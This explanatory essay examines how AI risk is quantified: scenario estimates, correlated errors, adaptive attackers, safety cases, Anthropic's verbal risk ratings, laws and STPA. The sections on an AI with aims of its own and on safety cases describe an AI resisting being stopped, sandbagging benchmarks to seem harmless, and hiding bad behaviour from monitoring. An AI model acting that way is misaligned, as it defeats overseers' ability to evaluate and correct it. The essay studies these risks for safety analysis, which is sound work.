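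*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto et al., 2025) uses broad bands of probability instead of exact figures. Its formula multiplies three probabilities: that an AI system has a dangerous ability, that somebody misuses the ability if it exists, and that the misuse leads to harm. If each lies between 1% and 10%, the result is between one in a million and one in 1,000. The bands make the lack of precision obvious, but a range this wide doesn't show whether the risk is above or below one in 100,000.

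Their search for dangers may be more useful than the bands. They go through an AI system's abilities, its knowledge, the tools and access it has, and the parts of society it could affect. They trace paths forward from these to possible harms, and backward from harms to the features that could cause them. This is less likely to miss a scenario than choosing nine familiar ones. Murray and colleagues object that it can produce an overwhelming number of scenarios, which is a problem when each one takes experts weeks to estimate.

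*Dark Speculation* (2025), by Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, separates the search for possible AI disasters from the estimates of their risk. One group writes detailed stories of possible disasters. Insurance underwriters, working independently of that group, then judge how likely each disaster is and what it would cost.

If underwriters give a $100 billion disaster a 1 in 2,000 chance of happening each year, the expected loss is $50 million a year, and an insurer would charge more than that to allow for uncertainty. This price gives a company a reason to add safeguards, as long as someone charges it and lowers it when the safeguards work. But if such a disaster has never happened, underwriters have no past claims to check their estimates against, and a tenfold error in the probability produces a tenfold error in the price.

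### Ten values, 45 relationships

Any two values in an analysis might be related, and n values form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so five values have 10 pairs and ten have 45. Jackson and colleagues report that most current analyses assume the values are independent, which they consider rarely justified. For example, an AI model that is good at one step of an attack is likely to be good at others.

Suppose an analysis multiplies ten estimates, each either double or half the true value. If the errors are independent, many of them cancel, and the result is typically wrong by a factor of about 9. If all ten errors go in the same direction, it is wrong by a factor of 1,024.

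Murray and colleagues deal with part of this problem. Each run of their simulation takes all its values from one expert, so a pessimist's high figures stay together. They also ask for the chance of each step given that the previous one succeeded. But they don't link the chance of success to the number of attackers, though they accept that easier attacks could attract more of them. If AI doubled the success rate and that doubled the number of attackers, losses would rise fourfold, but an analysis without the link would predict only a twofold rise.

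Commenters on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, an online post about the method, noted that profitable attacks could multiply, but also that heavy losses would push firms to improve their defences. One person who replied agreed but doubted that asking experts directly for an overall estimate would work better, since experts often disagree about what even a narrow question means.

The analysts could estimate all 45 relationships, but each estimate would be another guess. The workshop participants saw this as a reason to use fewer values.

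### Can anyone check the estimates?

Murray and colleagues argue that numbers make mistakes easier to discover. If an analysis predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the damage doesn't rise, the analysis is wrong somewhere. But smaller errors could go unnoticed. *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, concludes that data on cybercrime are too incomplete to reveal a gradual increase caused by AI. In one survey that the ransomware analysis uses, the average cost of recovery fell from $2.83 million to $1.53 million in a single year. If an analysis predicted that AI would raise losses by half, it might be impossible to tell whether it was right.

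Checking one step at a time is easier. In an uplift study, researchers compare how well people do with access to an AI model and how well others do without it. The UK's AI Security Institute commissioned one on cyberattacks, published in May 2026 as RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, which concentrated on people below expert level. Such a study can correct the estimate for a single step, much as a test of a diesel generator corrects one number in a fault tree. It can't measure how many gangs will form, and its results apply only to the AI models it tested.

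Analysts can also vary each input to see which guesses affect the result most, so researchers know what to study next. But this can't show whether the analysis includes the right scenarios.

Murray and colleagues checked their baseline figures in a different way, by secretly changing three of the twelve probabilities they sent to an expert reviewer, along with the reasons for them. The reviewer objected to all three. This is encouraging, but it involved only one reviewer, and an expert who can spot planted errors may still make the same honest mistakes as the analysts.

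The use of AI systems as experts most needs checking, because eight of the nine cyber scenarios rely on it entirely. In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' estimates of the chance of success at each step were on average within 6% of the human experts'. Their estimates of quantities such as the number of gangs were often lower, by up to 70%. The simulated experts also sometimes predicted less harm from an AI model that could solve harder tasks, even though they had been told it could solve all the easier ones too.

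There are good practical reasons to use AI personas as experts. Murray and colleagues approached 43 human experts, and nine agreed to take part. The ransomware scenario alone required 50 estimates from each, and a full study can take up to a month of part-time work. But five personas played by one AI model are not independent experts. Their answers varied less than the humans' did, which may only reflect their shared training. Jackson and colleagues also point out that it is circular to ask an AI system how dangerous AI systems are.

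### A threat that chooses its moves

An attacker looks for the weakest part of a defence, which makes an attack different from a pump failure in a reactor. American analysts argued about what this difference means for event trees long before they applied event trees to AI.

In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security completed its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment, which used an event tree to compare 28 biological agents. Some branches represented terrorists' decisions, such as which agent to use, and experts assigned these decisions probabilities as if they were chance events. The National Academies' review, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), recommended that nobody base decisions on the assessment until the department had corrected the faults in it. It also recommended that the department explore models of terrorists as intelligent adversaries pursuing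 their own goals.

Suppose attackers can take either of two routes. Route A works 30% of the time and route B 25%, and experts think that 60% of attackers choose A, so 28% of attacks succeed overall. A new defence cuts A's success rate to 5%. If the analyst assumes that attackers choose between the routes as before, the overall success rate falls to 13%, and the defence seems to prevent more than half of the successful attacks. But if all attackers switch to B, the rate falls only to 25%.

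An analysis that holds attackers' choices fixed can also undervalue a defence. If the defence makes both routes unattractive, some attackers may give up, and an analysis with a fixed number of attempts leaves out that effect.

In *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010) defended probabilistic methods, arguing that no single method was likely to be enough and that event trees could be useful alongside methods that model the attackers' decisions. This is reasonable because the alternatives need guesses too. To predict that terrorists will choose the most damaging route, an analyst has to guess what they want and what they believe will work. Experts can also revise their estimates of the attackers' choices for each new defence, which would fix the example above if the experts foresaw the switch.

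Brown and Cox (2011) replied to this kind of defence in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*. They argued that even unbiased, well-calibrated experts can give misleading probabilities, because attackers may act on information that the experts don't have. Suppose there are ten ways to attack, and a defender correctly judges that each has an independent 10% chance of working. An attacker who picks one at random has a 10% chance of success, but one who can secretly test all ten first has a 65% chance of finding at least one that works. A defender who applies the 10% estimate to the second attacker greatly underestimates the risk. Brown and Cox recommended choosing defences that remain effective across the different probabilities attackers might act on.

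How much this matters for AI misuse depends on who the attackers are. Ransomware gangs choose their victims too, but they attack so often that their choices show up in the records. A forecast for the next year can start from last year's pattern, as long as the analysts revise it when defences or tools change. Burglars avoid houses with alarms, but burglaries are also frequent enough for insurers to price the risk. A government planning one act of sabotage, or a terrorist group planning one attack, leaves no such pattern, and it may have spent years learning things that the analysts don't know.

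### An AI system with aims of its own

Some researchers fear that an AI system could pursue goals its developers never intended and resist attempts to stop it. Murray and colleagues call this risk loss of control and hope their method will eventually cover it. But the risk has no baseline, because the problem does not exist without AI. According to *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, work on loss of control is following a very different, more qualitative approach.

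Brown and Cox's argument applies even more strongly here, because the adversary would also be taking the tests. Unlike a ransomware gang, an AI system trying to seem harmless could lower its own benchmark scores by deliberately doing badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Murray and colleagues recognise that this would make every estimate based on the scores too low at once, like a common-cause failure, and that the chance of it could matter more than any other input. The circularity of using AI systems as experts would also become more serious, since the system under study, or a closely related one, might be supplying the estimates.

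An AI system may have no such aims, and then its failures would be more like design errors, which testing can partly reveal. Analysts don't know which is the case, but they can avoid guessing by assuming that the system is hostile and asking what it could do with the access it has. Similarly, American nuclear rules require applicants to show that a reactor would survive its design-basis accidents, however unlikely those accidents are.

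Touzet and colleagues found that all five industries they surveyed, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, combine requirements of this kind with probabilities. They doubt that AI developers can yet meet these requirements, because nobody designed the inner workings of AI systems part by part, as engineers design a reactor. Limits outside the system may be easier to demonstrate. For example, an engineer can show that a computer has no network connection without understanding the AI model that runs on it.

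### Rankings, safeguards and yearly harm

A step-by-step analysis supports some conclusions much better than others, and the best supported are probably about bottlenecks, the steps that stop most attackers. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* studied programs that spread by themselves and destroy data. It identified the main obstacle for attackers as developing one rare and powerful kind of software exploit. Developers don't need to know the yearly damage to watch for AI models that are getting close to this ability.

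Finer rankings are less reliable. In the nine cyber scenarios, Murray and colleagues divided the effect of AI among the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage. These factors multiply, so the analysts could compare them using logarithms. For example, if AI doubles the number of attackers and quadruples the damage, the attackers account for a third of the increase and the damage for two-thirds. No single factor was the main one across the scenarios. The rankings also depend on who answered the questions. The simulated experts gave lower figures than the humans for quantities but similar ones for the chance of success at each step, so the number of attackers probably looks less important in their answers than it would in the humans' answers.

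A comparison of safeguards can be correct even when the estimate of total loss is far off. If one safeguard halves an attacker's chance of success at a necessary step and another cuts it by a tenth, the first prevents five times as much harm whether the yearly loss is $9 million or $1.75 billion, because errors in the other values cancel. The comparison fails if attackers can get around one safeguard more easily than the other, so analysts have to consider how attackers would respond.

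The workshop participants also pointed out that two analyses may disagree about yearly damage and still agree on which of three measures works best, which can be enough for a decision. That agreement is weaker evidence if the analyses share their assumptions.

Deciding whether a safeguard is worth its cost requires an absolute figure for the losses. If the ransomware range for the AI of autumn 2025 is right, a measure that halved the losses would save between $4 million and $870 million a year. A measure costing $2 million would be worth buying anywhere in that range, but the analysis couldn't show whether one costing $50 million would be.

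The estimates of yearly harm are the least supported. The ransomware baseline may be right to within a factor of ten, because it starts from records and roughly matches a count of real payments. The estimates that include AI depend on how experts interpret a puzzle score, and the human and simulated experts disagreed by more than the analysis could resolve.

Adding up the nine scenarios wouldn't give the total harm from AI-assisted cyberattacks either. The sum could be too low, because the analysts leave out many kinds of attack, or too high, because the scenarios assume that criminals get past every safeguard on the AI model and that their victims don't improve their defences. A regulator therefore couldn't safely use it as either a minimum or a maximum, although some workshop participants suggested treating such totals as a lower bound.

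## Should an AI safety case contain a probability?

Someone has to decide whether a new AI model is safe enough to release, even when estimates of its yearly harm are too weak to settle the question. The developer can set out its reasons in a safety case, with or without a probability. British offshore oil companies have written safety cases of both kinds.

### Offshore platforms and the Nimrod

In July 1988, gas escaped and exploded on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, and 167 people died. Many had gathered in the accommodation block to wait for rescue. A public inquiry under Lord Cullen recommended that operators submit a safety case for every platform, and regulations made this compulsory in 1992. In *Quantifying Risk and How It All Goes Wrong*, Miller (2018) recounts that the regulations also required quantified risk analysis and allowed accidents to make the workers' refuge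 unusable no more than once in 1,000 years. The government removed both requirements in 2005. Miller, a safety consultant, has won approval for safety cases that contain no probabilities.

Miller spent ten years building and applying quantified models before giving them up. One objection concerns the leak records behind them. Most recorded leaks are small ones from worn seals and loose gaskets, whereas major accidents usually have other causes, such as brittle metal, a design error or a maintenance mistake. Analysts fit a curve through the small leaks and extend it to the large ones.

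They also sort leaks by type of equipment, which can hide the cause. On Piper Alpha, the gas escaped from a flange (a bolted pipe joint) where workers had removed a valve and fitted a cover loosely. An analyst would count this as a flange leak, though the flange hadn't failed. The causes included errors in the permits for maintenance work and a poor handover between shifts. Miller reports that some designers have replaced flanges with welded joints to lower the calculated risk. That can make a plant less safe, because flanges let workers isolate and inspect equipment.

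Miller distrusts both totals and comparisons between risks. If the estimates for two hazards are both ten times too high, the calculated benefit of fixing one instead of the other is also ten times too high. This is a good objection to using the figures in a cost-benefit analysis, but an error shared by both estimates doesn't change which hazard ranks higher.

Miller's alternative is a "well-reasoned argument" that the operator has reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. In Britain, this means taking a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. To decide how strong a control room's walls should be, for example, engineers would identify the worst leak they could reasonably foresee, perhaps from a 25-millimetre hole in the worst place, and calculate the resulting blast. An inspector can challenge this more easily than a frequency curve. But engineers are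 still judging likelihood when they call a 25-millimetre hole foreseeable and a larger one unforeseeable, and they don't have to state the probability they had in mind. Miller reports that the approach worked every time and saved money, but he is a consultant describing his own projects.

A safety case can also fail for reasons that have little to do with numbers. In September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a hot air duct. BAE Systems had completed a safety case for the Nimrod about a year earlier, but it missed this danger. The Nimrod Review, published in 2009 by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork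 to confirm this. The company's engineers left about 40% of the hazards they had listed unresolved, and the independent adviser approved the work without examining it properly. Haddon-Cave suggested renaming safety cases "risk cases", so that their writers would start by looking for danger.

### Putting a number on an AI safety case

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to calculate how confident a developer could be in an AI safety case. They used a published template for an "inability" argument, the argument that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous ability. The template's main claim is that releasing the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. This rests on two further claims: that the model wouldn't give attackers real help with known kinds of attack, even without safeguards, and that it poses no risk of new kinds of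 attack.

Developers can test a model on known kinds of attack, but not on attacks that nobody has invented yet. For those, the template relies on the developer noticing a new kind of attack after release and switching the model off in time. Barrett and colleagues analysed one small part of this argument, the claim that the developer would do so within seven days. They made up the following figures to show the method.

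| Claim | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Monitoring detects every new kind of attack within one day | 60% |
| Staff update the safety case within five days | 90% |
| The company takes the model offline within one more day | 80% |

These multiply to 43%. The argument also depends on four supporting assumptions, for example that no time is lost between the steps and that a shutdown drill resembles a real emergency. Including those lowers the result to about 20%.

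The claims probably aren't independent, since one overstretched team might be responsible for all three steps. A more cautious method adds up the doubts and subtracts the total from 100%. The doubts in the table are 40%, 10% and 20%, which would leave confidence of at least 30%. Including doubts about the four assumptions brings the total above 100%, so the lower limit on confidence falls to zero. The paper lists independence as an assumption of this method too, but the lower limit holds whether or not the claims are independent.

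To reach 95% confidence in this one claim, the developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each of its seven parts. For a full safety case with 100 such parts, it would need 99.95% in each. It's hard to see how anyone could be so confident that executives would switch off a profitable product within a day.

As with Carlsmith's stages, the result also depends on how finely the analyst divides the argument. Replacing one vague step with three careful ones can lower the product even though the argument has improved. Bloomfield and Rushby, who developed the method, let analysts correct for this by adjusting the result by hand, but this brings back the personal judgement that the calculation was supposed to limit. They say the absolute values mean little, and recommend using the results mainly to compare arguments or decide where more work would help.

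Since some of the inputs are forecasts, Barrett and colleagues tried generating them with a panel of 50 experts simulated by one small OpenAI model. On 100 forecasting questions with known answers, the panel was better calibrated than the human forecasters on the website Metaculus. The researchers then used the panel to estimate the probability of possible flaws in the safety case. The estimates were 67% that developers' incentives would discourage a shutdown and 19% that a model would scheme to get around its training. Over ten runs, the estimates typically varied by only four to seven percentage points. That shows the panel is consistent, but not that it is accurate, because the same model could make the same error in every run.

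Barrett and colleagues' most useful rule, which involves no probability, is that any unresolved doubt about a claim makes it "unsupported", along with every claim that depends on it, up to the main one. On the Nimrod, this rule would have stopped the safety case until somebody had dealt with the open hazards. Barrett and colleagues also want the developer to appoint people inside and outside the company to find flaws. In one example they cite, outside reviewers discovered that a missile defence system could launch by accident.

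Practitioners seem to prefer this kind of scrutiny to the arithmetic. In interviews that the paper cites, 13 of 19 practitioners had a negative view of calculating confidence in safety cases, and only one had a positive view.

### Confidence is not the chance of harm

Even if the calculation produced a reliable 95%, the figure would measure how often such predictions are right, not the probability that the model is harmless. Barrett and colleagues compare it to the record of a weather forecaster whose predictions of sunshine come true 19 times out of 20. That record doesn't measure how hard it rains on the other days.

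For example, a developer might be 95% confident that its model adds at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a $1 billion cyberattack. The remaining 5% is the chance that this claim is wrong, not the chance of an attack. If the true figure in that case is at most 1 in 5,000, the overall chance is at most about 1 in 9,500. If it could be as high as 1 in 10, the overall chance could be as high as about 1 in 200. A safety case that reports only the 95% omits how large the risk could be if the claim is wrong, so readers can't tell these two situations apart.

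A developer can also raise its confidence by making a weaker claim. It's easier to be sure that a model has at most a 1% chance of causing a $1 billion loss than that it poses no cyber risk, so a confidence figure means little without the exact claim.

Even if the seven-day claim is true, an attack might do its damage in two days. The example's response is that no new kind of attack has yet caused more than $1 billion of damage within seven days of its detection, so one that uses AI won't either. But that record comes from attackers without the new model, so it is weak evidence of what attackers could do with it.

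### Anthropic's ratings in words

In October 2025, Anthropic published an early AI safety case, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which concluded that the risk was "very low, but not fully negligible". *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes the six months of work behind the 60-page report, which drew on hundreds of people and covered nine routes to catastrophe. The evaluator METR, in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), quotes Anthropic's explanation that "very low, but not fully negligible" means the models don't pose "a significant risk", which is also undefined.

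The company now publishes such reports regularly. In the February edition, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a table that rates four risks.

| Risk | Rating | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A model sabotages the organisation using it | Very low but not negligible | Tests found no dangerous, consistent goals; internal monitoring |
| AI automates research and development too fast | Very low | The model is far from doing all the necessary work itself |
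| Small groups make known chemical or biological weapons | Very low but not negligible | Filters, vetting of users, and searches for ways around the filters |
| Better-resourced groups make new ones | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Judgement that the model can't yet help them enough |

The ratings have no probabilities or time limits attached. The report says sabotage is a priority because it could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half or more. But it doesn't say how likely that catastrophe was already, so nobody can calculate the added risk. Anthropic concludes that its work passes "a societal cost-benefit test". It may be right, but someone who takes "very low" to mean one in a hundred could reasonably disagree about that with someone who takes it to mean one in a million.

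Verbal ratings can still show whether a risk is rising or falling. In an April update on its Claude Mythos Preview model, Anthropic rated the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". In June it corrected the summary of a system card from "low" to "very low" to match the rest of the document, so it evidently considers the difference important. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that by August the company had raised its rating for misalignment (models acting on aims their developers didn't intend) to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. The risk had gone up, but outsiders can't tell from these ratings whether it had doubled or risen a hundredfold.

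The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) resembles a step-by-step risk analysis with words in place of numbers. It claims that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in general, and unknown to Anthropic, is "very unlikely". Four lines of evidence support this claim, of which two lead to the rating "unlikely" and two only to "somewhat unlikely".

Putting numbers on these words shows how much the conclusion depends on whether the lines of evidence are independent. Suppose someone starts at even odds, and each line of evidence alone would lower the chance to 10% ("unlikely") or 30% ("somewhat unlikely"). If the four lines are independent, together they lower it to about 0.2%. If they all depend on the same assumption, they may lower it only to 10%. They do share the assumption that a model can't hide bad behaviour from Anthropic's tests and monitoring, since much of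 the evidence would be misleading if it could. The report argues separately that a model is unlikely to be able to do this.

A numerical rating would not have prevented every mistake. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap in filtering, which the August report disclosed, and Anthropic's downgrade of its own February safety verdict. The February rating on known weapons relied partly on the filters, so analysts who didn't know that some were off would have got a percentage wrong too.

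Outside reviewers have challenged the reports without needing probabilities. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the February report didn't adequately support its "very low" rating for automated research. After the August edition, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR had access to extensive private data for that review.

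The terms of such reviews matter, as the Nimrod's adviser showed. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review, which relied on the company's report alone. They say that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they didn't change their conclusions. METR's later review had better terms because Anthropic could redact only private information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions.

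### What the law requires

Current AI laws set some numerical thresholds for how severe a harm is, but none for how likely it is.

| Rule | How bad? | How likely? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Listed kinds of large-scale risk, with no death toll | The company sets its own criteria |
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident | "Foreseeable and material" |
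| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Largely as in California | Largely as in California |

The EU Code is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it must estimate the probability and severity of each serious risk, which they may express as a number, a band or a word such as "unlikely". They must also define in advance how much risk they will accept, normally as tiers based on what a model can do. The Code calls for "state of the art" methods of risk modelling, but Jackson and colleagues point out that it doesn't define them and that experts don't agree on what they are.

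SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risk and what thresholds they use to recognise dangerous abilities. Its figure of 50 deaths defines how severe an incident must be to count as catastrophic, not how likely it must be. The law distinguishes a model with a one in a million chance of causing such an incident from one with a one in ten chance only by the words "foreseeable and material". Anthropic doesn't use this definition in its risk reports. According to a footnote, the reports concern even worse outcomes, such as threats to humanity's existence, and the company addresses the legal definition in other documents.

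The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further. It would have banned the release of a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, but it set no numerical limit on the probability of such harm. The governor negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. The law takes effect in January 2027.

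In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed mandatory risk assessments for the leading AI companies, with outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. The government could also block risky training under his proposal. The wording of an assessment would then matter much more, because officials would need a standard for deciding when a risk was too high, and a company could contest a decision that depended on the difference between "low" and "very low".

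### A binding limit on risk

A government could set a numerical limit on risk, such as a rule that no model may add more than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a cyberattack costing over $1 billion. The best reason for such a limit is that it concerns the harm itself. It would apply equally to any kind of AI system, and a company couldn't satisfy it by redefining which abilities are dangerous. The government would also have to state publicly how much risk it accepts.

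The main problem with a limit is that nobody can reliably tell whether a model meets it. The ransomware estimates ranged over a factor of 200, and even for a reactor, Watts Bar, the owner's and regulator's estimates fell on opposite sides of a limit. A company that produced the lowest estimate would pass most easily. A limit could still work where every credible estimate is far above it.

### Numbers behind a limit on capability

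In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung propose a compromise in which companies decide how much risk is acceptable, use that figure to help set limits on what a model may be able to do without further safeguards, and base their decisions mainly on those limits. Koessler and her colleagues expect risk estimates to play a more direct role if they become more reliable.

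Suppose 20 criminal groups each have a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of carrying out a disastrous attack, for a total of about 0.2%. If society would accept an additional 0.2%, developers could release a model that at most doubles each group's chance of success. Researchers can look for that effect in an uplift study, at least for some steps of an attack. The best reason for this approach is that developers can test a model's abilities before release but can't observe a yearly probability of disaster.

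The main drawback of the limit is that it hides the uncertain numbers behind it. If there are really 100 such groups, a model that doubles their chances adds a percentage point of risk, five times the accepted amount, and no test of the model would reveal that the assumed number of groups was wrong. Companies would therefore have to publish the calculation along with the limit. They can also change a limit they set themselves. Anthropic's August report lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. An update may be an improvement, but outsiders can judge that only if they know how much risk each version was meant to allow.

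Capability limits also work better for misuse than for loss of control. If criminals would use any model that helped them, the danger depends largely on what the model can do. The danger from a model acting on its own also depends on what it tends to do, which capability tests don't measure.

### Structured analysis without probabilities

Nancy Leveson, who investigated the Therac-25 accidents, developed a method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) that uses no probabilities. It treats safety as a matter of control. A controller, such as a person or a computer, gives commands to a process and learns its state from sensors. Analysts proceed in four steps:

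1. They list the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them.
2. They draw who or what controls each part of the system, and what feedback they receive.
3. They look for commands that would be unsafe if given, left out, mistimed, or stopped too soon.
4. They work out how each unsafe command could come about.

Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, applied STPA to AI systems. The best reason to use STPA is that it needs no failure rates and can identify accidents in which nothing breaks. An AI system may behave exactly as its developers trained it to and still cause harm because of how it interacts with people and other equipment.

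In the seven-day shutdown example, an analyst using STPA would ask why the shutdown order might not come or might not work, rather than give the shutdown a confidence of 20%. The monitoring might depend on another copy of the same model, which overlooks the same problem. Executives might wait for more evidence. The company might switch off its own servers while a customer's copy keeps running. Each answer suggests a repair, such as using a separate monitor or giving one named person the authority to stop the model.

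The main drawback of STPA is that it doesn't show which of these failures is most likely, or when the developer has done enough. The Shuttle's list of 4,686 critical items had a similar problem because it set no priorities. Barrett and colleagues say that their framework doesn't address alignment or whether anyone should train or release a more capable model. It covers a simple arrangement with one controller, and leaves out groups of AI agents and systems that improve themselves. Whether it would work for AI far more capable than today's is unknown, and they say there can't yet be any evidence.

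A company that signed the EU Code couldn't rely on STPA alone, because the Code also requires an estimate of probability, though a verbal estimate such as "unlikely" would be enough.
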